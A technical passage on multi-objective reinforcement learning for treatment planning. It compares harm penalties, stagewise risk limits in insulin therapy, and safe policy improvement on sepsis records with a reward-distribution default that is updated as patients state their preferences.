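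A penalty on harm cannot reliably reproduce this result. If the penalty is below 0.75 units of benefit per unit of harm, the aggressive regimen scores higher than the moderate one, and harm is 8. If it is above 0.75, harm is 4 or less. At exactly 0.75 the two regimens tie, and the score doesn't favor the mix with a harm of 5. Raising the penalty doesn't help either, since above 3 even the gentle regimen scores worse than no treatment.

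A penalty also allows exceptions that a limit would rule out. Suppose a severe reaction subtracts 100 points from the reward. A drug with a 2% risk of it then loses 2 points on average, so the software will still recommend the drug if its other effects add 3. A 1% limit on average risk would rule out giving everyone this drug, but a policy could still give it to a third of patients and keep the average below 1%. The designer has to remove the drug from the list of actions to ensure that nobody gets it.

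#### Risk limits in diabetes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls*, set a separate limit on risk for each stage of treatment. They argue that combining benefit and risk in one utility function is subjective and doesn't strictly control risk. They applied their method to the DURABLE trial, which compared insulin treatments for type 2 diabetes. The benefit was a fall in HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and the risk was hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar.

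The analysis covered 1,360 patients, who took either insulin glargine once a day or an insulin mix twice a day for the first 24 weeks. Those whose HbA1c stayed too high then moved to a more intensive treatment. The table gives median results on test patients over 100 random splits of the data. The risk scores use the logarithm of the number of episodes, scaled to four weeks.

| Limit in stage 1 | Limit in stage 2 | Total fall in HbA1c | Risk in stage 1 | Risk in stage 2 |
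|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.713 | 1.040 | 0.347 |
| 1.005 | None | 1.620 | 0.922 | 0.347 |
| 0.948 | 0.334 | 1.520 | 0.874 | 0.311 |
| 0.893 | 0.334 | 1.471 | 0.844 | 0.311 |

Without limits, the rule assigned everyone to start on the twice-daily mix and moved those who needed more treatment to a stronger mix three times a day. With a first-stage limit of 1.005, about half of patients started on the twice-daily mix. With a second-stage limit, all patients who needed more treatment got basal-bolus therapy instead of the stronger mix.

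The median risks were all within the limits, but results varied between divisions of the data. With the limit of 1.005, the typical deviation from the median was 0.107, more than the 0.083 gap between the median risk and the limit, so the rule probably exceeded its limit in some divisions. The limits also apply to the average across patients, so some people could have many episodes even if the rule met its limit.

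Setting a limit is still a value judgement. With the limit at 1.005, the risk score was 0.118 lower and the HbA1c reduction was 0.093 points smaller, which implies an exchange rate between the two. Liu and colleagues used the average risks in the trial, 0.948 and 0.334, as two of their limits, but patients might prefer others.

Their method also assumes that each stage's risk depends on the current treatment and not on earlier ones. This lets the software work backwards one stage at a time. The assumption is reasonable for low blood sugar soon after an insulin dose, but it would fail for chemotherapy that damages the heart a little with each cycle.

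#### No worse than current care

A constrained MDP requires limits set in advance. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas and colleagues) bases them on current care. The user weights the objectives, and the software looks for the policy with the highest weighted return among those that, with high probability, do about as well as current care or better on every objective. The policy departs less from current care in states where the records provide little evidence.

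They tested this on the records of 20,954 sepsis patients. One reward gave +100 for survival and −100 for death, and the other subtracted 10 each time a policy used a treatment that appeared fewer than ten times in the training data for the patient's state. The table gives off-policy estimates. Higher survival scores are better, and higher rare-treatment scores mean more use of rare treatments.

| User's weights | Policy | Survival score | Rare-treatment score |
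|---|---|---|---|
| – | Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Survival only | Weighted sum | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Survival only | With protection | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Equal | Weighted sum | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Equal | With protection | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| Avoiding rare treatments only | Weighted sum | 58.3 | 0.04 |
| Avoiding rare treatments only | With protection | 76.1 | 0.07 |

The protection mattered most when the weights were extreme. Without it, a user who cared only about avoiding rare treatments would have got a policy with worse estimated survival than current care. When all the weight was on survival, the protection removed most of the apparent gain. That gain may not be real, because few records exist for the rare treatments it depended on.

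The formal bound is much weaker than these results. It allows each objective to fall by up to ε × v_max/(1 − γ), where ε limits how far the policy may depart from current care and v_max is the highest possible return. With γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.01 allows a loss as large as v_max.

Protecting every objective can also stop patients from making trade-offs they want. If current care is the moderate regimen, the software could recommend neither the aggressive one, which causes more harm, nor the gentle one, which brings less benefit. A patient in palliative care who would accept a shorter life in exchange for fewer side effects could not get the gentle regimen, even if she asked for it.

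### Using a reward distribution until the patient can choose

The table compares these methods with a reward distribution. All of them also depend on an adequate transition model or good records.

| Method | What the clinician supplies | What it guarantees | Who decides the trade-off | If the patient cannot say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward distribution | Probabilities for the coefficients and a level of caution | A return that a stated share of patients reach | The designer, in advance | The same policy still applies |
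| Policies for many weights | Objectives and a range of weights | The best plan for the chosen weights, if the software solves the problem exactly | The patient or doctor | Somebody else must choose the weights |
| Questionnaire-based rules | Outcomes and a questionnaire | The best average result for the estimated weights, if the statistical model is right | The patient, through the answers | The software needs a population estimate |
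| Lists of treatments | One reward and a largest acceptable loss | A limited loss by that reward, whatever the choices | The patient and doctor, within the list | The doctor can use any listed treatment |
| Limits on harm | The highest acceptable average for each harm | Average harm within the limits, apart from estimation error | Whoever sets the limits | The same limits apply |
| Improvement on current care | Weights and an acceptable chance of error | No objective much worse than under current care, with high probability | Whoever sets the weights, within bounds set by current care | The bounds still apply |

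A reward distribution is most useful for patients who cannot state their preferences, such as someone unconscious with sepsis. If a patient can state her preferences, it makes little sense to keep planning for values she doesn't hold. A hospital can therefore use the distribution as a default and update it as the patient answers questions.

With the specialist's curve, the gentle regimen has the best 90% guarantee, 0.43. Suppose the patient wakes up and accepts 15 extra points of side-effect risk for a 10-point better chance of a year without progression. Her w must then be above 0.5, so the software removes the part of the curve below 0.5 and rescales the rest. The moderate regimen now has the best guarantee, 1.77. If she would also accept 22.5 extra points for the same benefit, her w is at least 0.6, and the aggressive regimen is best for her whatever the exact value. If she had refused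 the first trade, the gentle regimen would have remained best, with a guarantee of 0.13.

The distribution can also produce a list of treatments. Before the patient answers, the aggressive, moderate and gentle regimens have 44%, 35% and 21% chances of being best for her, so the doctor should discuss all three. After she accepts the first trade, the chances are 70%, 30% and zero, and the gentle regimen drops off the list. This list can include regimens that suit very different patients, unlike a list of treatments with nearly equal scores. The designer should remove any forbidden doses before these calculations, so that they stay excluded whatever she answers.

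The choice of default also depends on how easily the doctor can change it. A patient who starts on a gentle drug can switch to a stronger one after she wakes up, but she can't undo an operation or repeat a treatment that she can have only once. Waiting can also harm her if the disease progresses in the meantime. A planner can weigh these effects if the MDP's state includes what the doctor knows about the patient's preferences and the chance that she will soon be able to state them.
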